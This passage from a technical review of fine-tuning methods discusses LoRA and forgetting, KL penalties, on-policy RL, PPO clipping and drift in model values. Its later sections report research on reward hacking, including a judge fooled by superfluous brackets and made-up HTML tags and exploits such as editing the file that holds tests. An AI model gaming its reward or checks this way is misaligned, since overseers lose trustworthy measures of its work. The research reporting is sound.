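Comparisons between kinds of adapter have the same weakness. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, reviewed 64 papers that introduced parameter-efficient methods and found clear evidence in only seven that the researchers had used validation data to choose among at least three learning rates for each method. They then compared six methods, tuning the learning rates and using three random seeds. Ordinary LoRA limited forgetting most consistently while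 remaining competitive on the new tasks. PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the strongest directions in the original weight matrix, often led to more forgetting. They didn't test full fine-tuning.

On this evidence, I don't think low rank itself protects old abilities. A low-rank adapter with ordinary settings often forgets little, which helps anyone who can't run a hyperparameter sweep, but this is partly because it learns less. Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate may do as well or better.

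### Which directions cause forgetting

The evidence points more towards fewer directions increasing forgetting than reducing it, so limiting their number is probably not what protects a model.

Any matrix can be broken down into pairs of directions, one for the input and one for the output, and each pair has a strength called a singular value. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning spreads its changes over 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical adapter has. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA adds a few strong directions unlike any in the original matrix, which they call intruder dimensions. In fully fine-tuned models, intruder dimensions almost never appeared among the ten strongest directions of a matrix. They also disappeared in a model trained on mathematics with LoRA at rank 2048.

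In a sweep over learning rates with a rank-8 adapter, the number of intruder dimensions had a Spearman correlation of 0.971 with the loss on pretraining text, a measure of forgetting. At the highest learning rates, LoRA caused more forgetting than the full fine-tuning baseline. As the section on measurement explained, a correlation in a learning-rate sweep is weak evidence, so an intervention on the intruder dimensions matters more. In Llama-2-7B with a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength cut forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength increased forgetting.

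In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) tested whether spreading an update more evenly across directions improves the trade-off between learning and forgetting. They measured the update's effective rank, which counts directions but gives little weight to weak ones. If one of eight directions has 93% of the total strength and the other seven have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.5. In ordinary LoRA, the effective rank was far below the nominal rank. Sawada and Goyal added a term to the loss that rewards a higher effective rank, and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of mathematics, translation and instructions in Hausa. Lower perplexity is better in both columns.

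| Method | Perplexity on new data | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 896 | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| LoRA, rank 896, with the added term | 4.53 | 14.65 |
| Full training of the same matrices (one run) | 5.64 | 16.56 |
| Three heavily restricted adapters | 9.7 to 11.5 | 13.0 to 13.2 |

Using more directions improved both learning and retention. The restricted adapters forgot least but barely fit the new data. Rank 896 is the maximum for these matrices, so the rank limit had no effect in the first two rows. Even so, LoRA forgot more of the Wikipedia text than full training did.

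These results also complicate the account based on intruder dimensions. The added term sharply reduced forgetting but barely changed the share of the update in unfamiliar directions (0.97 against 0.96). The two may be reconciled by a finding from Li and colleagues that, across all six of their methods, undoing changes to the strongest original directions reduced forgetting more than undoing changes to weaker ones. Forgetting may depend on both where an update falls and how evenly it is spread, and the rank does not determine either.

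### Adding a penalty or a cap

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, start from the observation that standard LoRA has no mechanism to stop an update from interfering with what the frozen weights encode. Their method, LaLoRA, runs text resembling the old domain through the model before training and estimates how sensitive the output is to each adapter weight. It then adds this term to the loss:

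penalty = (λ/2) · sum over adapter weights of [ sensitivity × (change in the weight)² ]

The sensitivities are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix, so the penalty roughly approximates the KL expansion in the measurement section, but is computed on old text rather than new prompts. On a Llama model trained for mathematics, LaLoRA had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than methods that choose weights by their activations or singular values. Raising λ shifted the balance towards retention.

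LaLoRA doesn't strictly bound the update. It estimates the sensitivities while B is zero, when a small change in A has no effect on the output. A's sensitivities are therefore all zero, and the penalty applies only to B. Halving B and doubling A leaves the update unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter. This is less of a problem in short runs, where Adam can move A only a limited distance.

Norm-bounded LoRA puts a strict cap on the update by parameterising the two matrices so that its spectral norm stays below a chosen δ. For a given input, the output of the adapted matrix therefore cannot change by more than δ times the input's length. Sawada and Goyal used this method in some experiments but found it hard to optimise. The cap applies to each matrix separately, and using it to limit the change in the model's outputs would require the same unknown sensitivity constant as the path-length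 bound.

### Reinforcement learning without the penalty

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, tested directly whether LoRA makes a KL penalty unnecessary. They trained LLaMA 7B with a learned reward model and a rank-8 adapter on the attention matrices. The model won 48.2% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model when trained without a penalty, and 46.7% and 47.5% when trained with two versions of the KL penalty.

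Without the penalty, the win rate held up, but the model moved further from its starting point. By step 180, its KL divergence was about six times as large as with the standard penalty. Win rates were highest when the divergence was between 0.05 and 0.12 nats per token, and fell above that range. Over a 200-token response, 0.12 nats per token adds up to 24 nats, at which point the worst-case bounds rule out almost nothing.

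Results on factual accuracy were more encouraging. The share of correct statements in generated biographies was 39.7% before reinforcement learning, 39.4% after LoRA training with a KL penalty and 38.4% after LoRA training without it. Another team's fully fine-tuned model scored 34.5% despite being trained with a KL penalty, but it also wrote longer biographies. Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware to run full fine-tuning without a penalty, so they could not show that LoRA had kept the model close to its starting point.

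Results from Thinking Machines give a reason to doubt that low rank keeps a model close to its starting point. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, adapters of rank 1 reached the same peak reward as full fine-tuning, because each sampled answer provides only about one bit of information: whether it was right. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each provides about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. The experiments measured learning, not forgetting. But if rank 1 doesn't restrict what a model can learn from a reward, it is unlikely to stop the model from learning to exploit the reward's errors.

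### Switching the adapter off

LoRA has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on how well it limits drift. Because training never changes W₀, skipping the product B · A gives back the starting model exactly. A developer can therefore compute a KL penalty with one set of large weights:

1. Run the policy on a response with the adapter on, and store the log-probabilities of the tokens.
2. Run the same response with the adapter off and without computing gradients. These are the reference's log-probabilities.
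3. Compute the penalty from the two, and update A and B.

A rank-8 adapter on all the main matrices of an 8-billion-parameter model has about 24 million parameters and takes about 50 MB, while a separate 16-bit copy of the model would take 16 GB.

The penalty still requires an extra forward pass. Thinking Machines counts three large multiplications per weight matrix for each token in full fine-tuning: one for the forward pass, one to pass gradients back to earlier layers, and one to compute the matrix's own gradient. LoRA avoids almost all of the third, but the reference's forward pass brings the total back to about three, the same as full fine-tuning without a penalty. In reinforcement learning, the extra pass adds proportionally less computation because the policy also has to generate the responses.

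LoRA weakens one of the main reasons for reference-free training. Sun and colleagues suggest that dropping the penalty would save the memory the reference model occupies, but LoRA makes most of that memory unnecessary. *Aryabhata 2* dropped the penalty because two models didn't fit on the available GPUs, a problem that an adapter would largely have avoided.

The developer has to check which model lies under the adapter. If SFT trained an adapter and preference training continues with the same one, switching it off recovers the model from before SFT, which is usually the wrong reference. The developer can avoid this by merging the SFT adapter into the model and starting a new one, or by keeping a frozen copy of the SFT adapter and switching between the two. After training, the developer can use the same switch to measure drift on any prompt, or to withdraw the update if it turns out to be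 harmful. Merging the preference-trained adapter removes this option unless the developer has saved the original weights.

### Rank and the four questions

Rank limits the number of independent directions in which each adapted matrix can change. It does not limit the size of the change or the divergence between the output distributions. The rank-one example with "Yes" can reach any KL divergence if its scale is large enough.

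The limit on directions holds for every prompt because it is a property of the weights. But an adapter leaves a matrix's output unchanged only for activations orthogonal to every row of A, and nothing in the training loss makes activations from old tasks orthogonal to those rows. A 32-layer model with seven adapted matrices per layer also has 224 such updates, each acting on activations that earlier ones have already changed.

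An adapter's fixed rank limits how many directions it can change a matrix in during one run, but the strength of the update can keep growing. Merging adapters from several runs loosens this limit because their ranks can add up. For example, six merged adapters of rank 8 can change a matrix in 48 directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot faster than full fine-tuning when adapters were trained and merged in sequence.

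No inequality relates an adapter's rank to how much a capability or value changes. In experiments, low-rank adapters reduce forgetting in many ordinary runs, but this advantage can shrink or reverse depending on the learning rate, the task and the number of training stages. Even the lowest possible rank doesn't protect a model's values, since rank-one adapters can produce emergent misalignment, as a later section describes.

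## Learning from the model's own samples, and clipped updates

On-policy training restricts what the model learns from. At each step the model writes its own responses, and the reward affects only which of them become more probable. Several teams have found that models trained this way forget little, even with no KL penalty. One theorem gives how far such training should move the model from its starting point, but that distance can be large, and ordinary training doesn't meet the theorem's premises.

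### Reweighting responses the model already gives

Suppose a prompt has one correct answer with three possible wordings. The starting model gives wording A 2% of the time, B 1% of the time and C one time in a million. The rest of its answers are wrong. On-policy training regularly samples A and B but almost never C, so the model ends with some mixture of A and B. SFT teaches whichever wording the examples use, even if it is C. A model that always gives C is 13.8 nats from the starting model in reverse KL, while the closest mixture of A and B is 3.5 nats away and just as correct.

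On-policy training also tends to stop changing the model once every sampled answer earns the same reward, because the updates then cancel on average. This happens because the gradient of log π, averaged over samples from π, is exactly zero, since the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. SFT on a fixed set of answers, by contrast, keeps raising their probability until the model has memorised them.

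### The theorem in *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this argument. Under their premises, policy-gradient training converges to a policy that always succeeds and, among all such policies, has the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. The premises are:

- **Binary reward.** Each response is right or wrong. Graded scores from a learned reward model fall outside the theorem.
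- **Finite outputs.** Each prompt has a finite set of possible responses, which any cap on length ensures.
- **A convex policy family.** The main text asks for a convex set of policies. The appendix asks for an exponential family in which every response has a nonzero probability. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent don't generally form such a family.
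- **An attainable solution.** The family contains a policy that always succeeds.
- **Convergence.** Each training step solves its own small optimisation problem exactly, or the errors over all steps add up to a finite total.

The proof alternates between two operations. The first discards the current policy's wrong responses and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. The second moves to the policy in the family that best fits this new distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues show that a policy-gradient step is a gradient step towards that fit.

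The distance follows from a short calculation. Let p be the starting model's success rate and q any policy that gives only correct responses. The starting probability of a correct response is p times its share of all correct responses, so

KL(q ‖ starting model) = KL(q ‖ starting model's correct responses, rescaled) − ln p

The first term is zero when q keeps the original proportions, which in the example means two A's for every B. The smallest possible distance is therefore −ln p. If training stops at a success rate s below 100%, the smallest distance is s · ln(s/p) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

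| Starting success rate | Smallest reverse KL at 90% success (nats) | Smallest reverse KL at 100% success (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | 12.1 | 13.8 |

The nearest solution can therefore be very far from the starting point. The theorem also applies to any answer the checking program accepts, including wrong ones. If the program accepts only a rare exploit, the nearest successful policy always uses that exploit.

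Sampling does delay such a discovery. Shenfeld and colleagues drew 64 responses per prompt, which gives a 47% chance of seeing a 1% response at least once. An exploit that the model tries once in a million responses would need about 10,000 prompts to have the same chance of appearing. Once it appeared, training would start to reinforce it.

Two of the premises are harder to satisfy than they look. Unless every possible response is correct, a policy that gives each one a nonzero probability will sometimes give a wrong answer, so we have to treat the perfect policy as a limit that training approaches.

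The convergence premise is a more practical problem, because ordinary training takes one small step and then draws new samples. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the equation for this process when the policy has separate parameters for each prompt. If two responses to the same prompt earn the same reward, the more probable one pulls further ahead as long as the model still makes mistakes. In the example, if we treat all the wrong answers as a single response, exact gradient steps bring the model to 97% accuracy, with a probability of about 94% on wording A and 3% on wording B. The nearest solution with that accuracy puts 65% on A and 32% on B. The extra distance is only about 0.3 nats, but it could be much larger when a correct answer has thousands of possible wordings.

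The theorem concerns reverse KL, although forward KL predicted forgetting slightly better in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy network. If the starting model sometimes gives a wrong answer, the forward KL from it to any policy that never does is infinite.

### Own samples or negative examples

The language-model experiments in *RL's Razor* used no KL penalty. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned mathematics, science questions or tool use through GRPO, its scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new tasks only with much larger drops on those benchmarks, and the difference was largest in mathematics. On the science questions, SFT had the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

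GRPO differs from SFT in where its responses come from and in counting wrong answers against the model. To separate the effects of these differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions.

| | Correct responses only | Correct and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed responses from other models | SFT | SimPO |

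1–0 Reinforce gives each correct sample a weight of 1 and ignores the wrong ones. It behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. At the same accuracy on the new task, the two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, had moved much less in KL and forgotten less than SimPO and SFT. Whether the responses came from the model being trained therefore mattered more than whether training used negative examples.

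This result is evidence against relying on SimPO alone to keep a model close, but the experiment differed from SimPO's usual conditions. The learning rates ran from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, 10 to 300 times those that Meng and colleagues used, and a small learning rate was one of their three reasons for expecting little drift. The loss, as written in the paper, also omits the division by length. And both the chosen and the rejected responses came from other models, whereas Meng and colleagues trained their Instruct models on the models' own responses. The experiment shows that SimPO's loss doesn't keep a model close under these conditions, but not how much of the drift came from the data and how much from the learning rate.

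### How fresh the samples need to be

*Retaining by Doing* supports the same conclusion with more tasks and models. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percentage points. Each cell shows the change on the new task, then the average change on the other tasks, which included two safety datasets.

| New task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +25.2, −27.8 | +17.8, −7.7 | +18.4, −3.4 |
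| MMLU questions | +11.1, −38.5 | +8.6, +0.1 | +14.6, +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5, −36.4 | +7.5, +0.8 | +60.4, +0.5 |

REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, uses the raw reward in this comparison, without subtracting an average. It learned less than GRPO on every task, so its low forgetting is weaker evidence. GRPO's result on the puzzles is stronger evidence because the model learned a great deal and lost nothing elsewhere.

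Neither a KL penalty nor clipping explains these results. GRPO without the penalty had a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned instruction following. The team also made each update immediately after sampling, so clipping never took effect. The size of the gap between SFT and GRPO is less certain, because Joshi and colleagues later found an SFT setting for the MMLU task that avoided the loss on other tasks.

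Lai and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning forgets less, in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), but they explained it differently. Shenfeld and colleagues take that explanation to be about negative examples, while *Retaining by Doing* describes it as implicit regularisation by the advantage estimate. These descriptions are related, because subtracting a group's average reward gives wrong answers a negative weight.

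The tests against the explanation are also nearly the same. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline subtracted, wrong answers don't affect REINFORCE's updates, as in 1–0 Reinforce. Both methods caused far less forgetting than SFT, so negative examples aren't necessary for low forgetting, though they may still help. On instruction following, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B both learned more and forgot less with GRPO than with REINFORCE. That difference could come from the negative examples or from the lower noise of GRPO's updates.

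SFT on correct answers that the starting model wrote before training caused severe forgetting, as in the earlier example of Qwen2.5-1.5B and the MMLU questions. Forward KL on MMLU was 3.0 after this SFT, compared with 0.4 after GRPO. According to the theorem, the starting model's own correct answers, in their original proportions, form the nearest perfect policy, so SFT on them should preserve the model well, as SFT on the low-KL labels did in the toy network. The likely reason it did not is that the team sampled only five answers per prompt and trained on the correct ones for two epochs, so the model could memorise a small sample instead of matching the whole distribution.

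SFT on new answers drawn from the model at the start of each epoch matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting, and it needs much less frequent sampling than reinforcement learning. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of fresh samples from slightly outdated ones.

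The team illustrates the mechanism with bell curves. The starting policy has one hump for old knowledge and a smaller hump near the new task. Reverse KL training, the counterpart of reinforcement learning, moves the smaller hump to the target and leaves the larger one in place. Forward KL training, the counterpart of SFT, takes probability from the old hump to cover the target sooner. If the policy has only one hump, reverse KL forgets slightly more than forward KL. With two humps, reverse KL also starts to forget when the target is far enough away.

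### Forgetting over a sequence of unfamiliar tasks

Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence. They chose tasks distant from what the models had already learned, using recent datasets on which the starting model scored poorly and assigned low probability to the correct answers. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model, and none of these runs had a KL penalty.

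| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five | Average on outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 59.5 |
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.3 | 44.7 | 51.8 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |

The three reinforcement learning methods lost 11 to 14 points on the tasks they had learned, while SFT lost more than 22. On the outside benchmarks, they lost 6 to 9 points and SFT lost almost 15. These are averages, and some individual scores changed more. GRPO lowered accuracy on RealworldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, from 68.2 to 47.6, but raised the score on the mathematics benchmark MathVista from 56.9 to 65.1.

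So the experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, but contradicts the claim that it hardly forgets. We would expect this pattern from the −ln p distance, because a task on which the model rarely succeeds requires a larger move, and each new task starts from wherever the last one ended. The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, since it didn't vary the starting success rate while holding everything else fixed.

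### Wrong answers that many prompts share

The theorem treats each prompt as if it had its own policy. In a real model, all prompts share the same weights, so training on one prompt changes the answers to others. Li and colleagues studied how this affects reward hacks in a network small enough for them to calculate every output probability exactly.

The network had about 100,000 parameters and gave two-digit answers to 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The team varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer but kept the number of verifier mistakes the same. They measured the hack fraction, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which was about 0.13 before reinforcement learning. True accuracy was about 44%.

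| Optimiser | Problems sharing the wrong answer | Final hack fraction | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1 | 0.051 | 0.926 |
| Plain gradient descent | 64 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Adam | 1 | 0.025 | 0.974 |
| Adam | 64 | 0.160 | 0.840 |

Each row shows results from the end of separate runs. With plain gradient descent, the hack fraction fell by more than half when only one problem accepted each wrong answer, but when every problem accepted the same wrong answer, it completely replaced the correct answers.

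Training on each problem pushes the shared weights towards the wrong answer if that answer is marked correct, and away from it otherwise. The strength of each push depends on how often the model already gives that answer to that problem. When the team gave each problem its own copy of the network, the final hack fraction no longer depended on how many problems shared the wrong answer, so sharing weights across prompts had caused that dependence.

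The sizes of these effects shouldn't be carried over to language models, because the team planted the wrong answers during the network's earlier training and, with Adam, the direction of the change depended on the learning rate. At three times the learning rate in the table, the widely accepted answer gained 0.60 in hack fraction instead of 0.03. The mechanism is still plausible at any scale, and it would favour exploits that work on every task, such as editing the file that contains the tests. Fixing one such exploit can raise true accuracy more than fixing the same number of scattered errors. In one comparison, the difference was 38 points.

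A KL penalty would have prevented the takeover, but it would also have preserved the starting ratio of right answers to wrongly accepted ones. The exact optimum multiplies the starting probability of every accepted response by the same factor, exp(1/β), before rescaling. If the starting model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a wrongly accepted one 10% of the time, the ratio stays at 4 to 1 for every β. Even with a vanishingly small β, the policy ends at 80% right and 20% wrong.

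The penalty thus preserves the starting model's mix of good and bad accepted answers, so its benefit depends on how well the starting model behaves. When only one problem accepted each wrong answer, training with Adam and no penalty cut the hack fraction by 0.104. Raising β to 0.3 removed this improvement and lowered true accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

### Gradient regularisation against reward hacking

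Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, with a small language model judging the answers. Without any regularisation, true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In similar runs, a smaller model fooled the judge by adding superfluous brackets and made-up HTML tags. Training was on-policy, with fresh samples for every update, so learning from its own responses did not protect the model.

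They subtract γ · ‖∇J‖² from the objective, where ∇J is the gradient of the average reward with respect to the weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. They argue that exploits often lie on sharp peaks of the measured reward, where a small change in the weights changes the reward greatly. Penalising the size of the gradient steers training towards flatter regions, where the reward tends to be more accurate. To apply the penalty, the trainer computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses and uses the difference between the two. In one set-up this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

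The table compares methods by true accuracy on GSM8K and by win rate on AlpacaFarm, a chat benchmark.

| Reward and model | Before | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, judge model, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, judge model, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, fixed rules, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, fixed rules, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
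| AlpacaFarm, learned reward, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty helped when a model supplied the reward but not when fixed rules did, which matches the pattern in the earlier recipes. Gradient regularisation helped in both cases, but it doesn't limit how far the model moves from its starting point. These tests also measured performance on the trained task rather than forgetting. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which language models don't have. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation could favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong.

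They found a similar effect when they kept the KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference with the current policy. On a summarisation task, these resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. If each round of training reaches its exact optimum, i rounds with penalty β are equivalent to one round with penalty β/i towards the original model. Each reset therefore loosens the reward-gain bound on the distance from the starting model.

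### What PPO clipping does

Most reinforcement learning recipes still contain clipping, even when they drop the KL penalty. It comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and GRPO inherits it. For each sampled token, let ρ be the probability that the current policy gives it, divided by the probability it had under the policy that wrote the response. With advantage A, the objective for the token is

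min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip replaces any ρ outside the band by the nearest edge, and ε is typically 0.2. If A is positive, the token's gradient disappears once ρ exceeds 1.2. If A is negative, it disappears once ρ falls below 0.8.

Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's ratio ρ outside the band, but it doesn't keep the ratio inside. Each batch starts at ρ = 1, so the first gradient step is unclipped and can overshoot the band. Once a token's own gradient is gone, the gradients of other tokens can still move its ratio further out, because they change the same weights. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stress in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that nothing then pulls the ratio back.

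The ratio is also a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. The total variation between two next-token distributions equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO uses |ρ − 1| for only the single token sampled. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how misleading this one-sample estimate can be.

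| Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Outside the band? | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | Yes | 0.0099 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | No | 0.19 |

Clipping blocks the small change but allows one that moves 19 times as much probability. A band that seems tight can therefore allow a large change in the probability of tokens the model was almost certain about.

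Recent alternatives change what the method measures, what happens beyond the limit, or both.

| Method | Quantity it limits | Effect beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO | Ratio for the sampled token | Gradient disappears |
| DPPO, from Qi and colleagues | Absolute change in the sampled token's probability, or an estimate of KL | Gradient disappears |
| CFPO | Ratio for the sampled token | Gradient pulls the token back |
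| DRPO, from Yao and colleagues | Absolute change in the sampled token's probability | Gradient pulls the token back |

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) introduced CFPO in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*. CFPO replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty, |A| · (ρ − 1)²/(2ε). For a single token, the ratio that maximizes the objective is then 1 + ε or 1 − ε, the same limits that PPO uses for clipping.

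Limits on each update matter for stability. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already sometimes solve. Without a limit, training eventually collapsed, even at learning rates as low as those usual in fine-tuning. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model give slightly different probabilities for the same weights, and this mismatch grew during the runs. To prevent the collapse, it was enough to block updates that cut the probability of a token from a poor response by more than 0.5, which made up at most 0.5% of all updates. The limit had to use the probabilities from the software that generated the responses, and runs that recomputed them with the training software collapsed.

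Çağatan and colleagues provide evidence on retention too. They trained Llama-3-8B on a learned reward with either a clipped objective or CFPO. Clipped training lost 12–16% of the model's performance on general benchmarks, while CFPO lost 4–5%. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the results were:

| Model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped training | 47.0 | 44.1 |
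| CFPO | 55.6 | 54.2 |

The score before training was 59.6. Replacing the clipping rule preserved 9 to 10 points, and adding the KL penalty preserved 1 to 3. The comparison used one model and one default penalty strength, so a stronger penalty might have preserved more. But the result suggests that how training limits each update can matter as much for retention as a term that refers to the starting model.

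### From one update to a whole run

After each batch, the updated policy generates the next responses, and the limit then applies to changes from that policy. None of these rules measures distance from the starting model.

Bounds on total variation add up over successive updates, as they do over training stages. If every update moves the policy by at most 0.01, the bound reaches 1 after 100 updates and is then uninformative, because total variation can't exceed 1. Limits on ratios multiply, so they grow even faster. If clipping strictly held every ratio below 1.2, a one-in-a-million token could still become certain after 76 updates, because 1.2⁷⁶ is just over a million. Small KLs between successive policies don't add up to a limit on the KL between the first and last, and in Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs KL kept growing although the algorithm limited each update.

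Trust-region theory promises something else, namely that the reward won't fall in any one update. Qi and colleagues prove that the true gain in reward is at least an estimated gain minus

2 · ξ · T · (T − 1) · D²

where ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, T the number of tokens, and D the largest total variation between the old and new next-token distributions. For a 1,000-token response with ξ = 1 and D = 0.01, the subtracted term is about 200, so the guarantee is empty. To bring it down to 0.1, D would have to be about 0.0002. And even a guarantee that held at every step would cover only the reward, which measures nothing outside the task.

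### The four questions for sampling and clipping

| | On-policy sampling | Clipped updates |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity it bounds | None in general; under the theorem's premises, reverse KL ends at −ln of the starting success rate | None strictly; it removes the incentive to move a sampled token's ratio beyond a band |
| Inputs | The theorem covers the training prompt; shared weights can change any other | Tokens in the current batch |
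| Long runs | Updates cancel on average once all samples earn the same reward, but a new task or an unbounded reward restarts the movement | The limit starts again with every batch |
| Capabilities and values | Usually less forgetting than SFT, with no protection against an exploitable reward | No bound; it helps to keep training stable |

Pinsker's inequality could connect the theorem's distance to capabilities, but only on the training prompts and only when the distance is tiny. The distance −ln p is below the earlier threshold of 0.02 nats only if the starting model already succeeds more than 98% of the time. On a task the model has yet to learn, even the nearest solution is too far from the starting model for the inequality to offer useful protection.

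## Drift in values and safety behaviour

No available bound is tight enough to guarantee that a model keeps its values while it learns a new task, so the evidence for any restraint has to come from experiments. Most experiments on forgetting measure knowledge, mathematics or code, and a model can keep its scores on these while changing what it favours, refuses or recommends. Accuracy benchmarks leave out questions with no correct answer, such as whether a country should restrict immigration, so their scores can't reflect a change in the model's stance on them.

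Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that ordinary training can change the values a model expresses. They put 550 questions on 11 value-laden topics to models at many points during training, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised Llama-3-3B's average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of this change came in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. Both shifts followed the leanings of the training data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Scores on MMLU and three other general benchmarks did not fall.

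These runs started from base models without any safety training, so the shifts aren't necessarily harmful. But the benchmarks would also have missed a harmful shift.

### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their SFT models on UltraFeedback for three epochs, using three kinds of preference training. The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive answer, in percentage points.

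| Topic | PPO, with a KL penalty | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

They describe these changes as minimal and attribute this to the chosen and rejected responses in such datasets rarely differing in stance. "Minimal" fits some of the figures, but not SimPO's 27-point shift on climate change, which is larger than the shift SFT on Alpaca produced on immigration. SimPO is the only one of the three methods without a reference policy, and it increased support the most on every topic. DPO moved the model more than its column suggests, since neutral answers lost 10 to 13 points and opposed answers gained most of them on two of the topics. Three topics are too few to rank the methods, and training ran three times as long as Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO.

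A second experiment used preference pairs that did differ in stance. For each of 9,453 prompts, a larger model wrote one response supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive response was the chosen one, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. SimPO moved the model less than DPO here but more on ordinary data, so whether the loss contained a reference policy didn't predict which of the two would cause more drift.

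Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's smaller drift to its target margin γ, arguing that training has little left to do once the gap between the responses reaches γ. If so, a larger γ should have let the model move further, but the drift hardly changed when they tried a wide range of values. SimPO's loss also still pushes at half its maximum strength when the gap reaches the margin. The learning rate, the value of β or the division by length could equally explain the smaller drift.

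The evidence for PPO's penalty is more direct, because raising β reduced the drift in stance and lowering β increased it. But the penalty didn't prevent the 20-point shift on climate change in the first experiment. For DPO, they report that a smaller β gave less drift, the reverse of what Meng and colleagues saw when they measured KL. A developer therefore can't assume that raising DPO's β will preserve a model's stances.

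### Training on mathematics and code

Developers more often adapt a model that has already had safety training. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four such models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming problems. They measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and stated willingness to accept shutdown.

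Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed measures of values and safety behaviour by an average of 5.0 percentage points in either direction, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers changed them by 1.5. A statistical test with a margin of 5 points found a shift in 18 of 60 combinations of model and measure after SFT, and in 3 after reinforcement learning. Individual changes after SFT ranged from −26 to +18 points, but improvements and losses were about equally common, so a single average alignment score would have shown almost no change.

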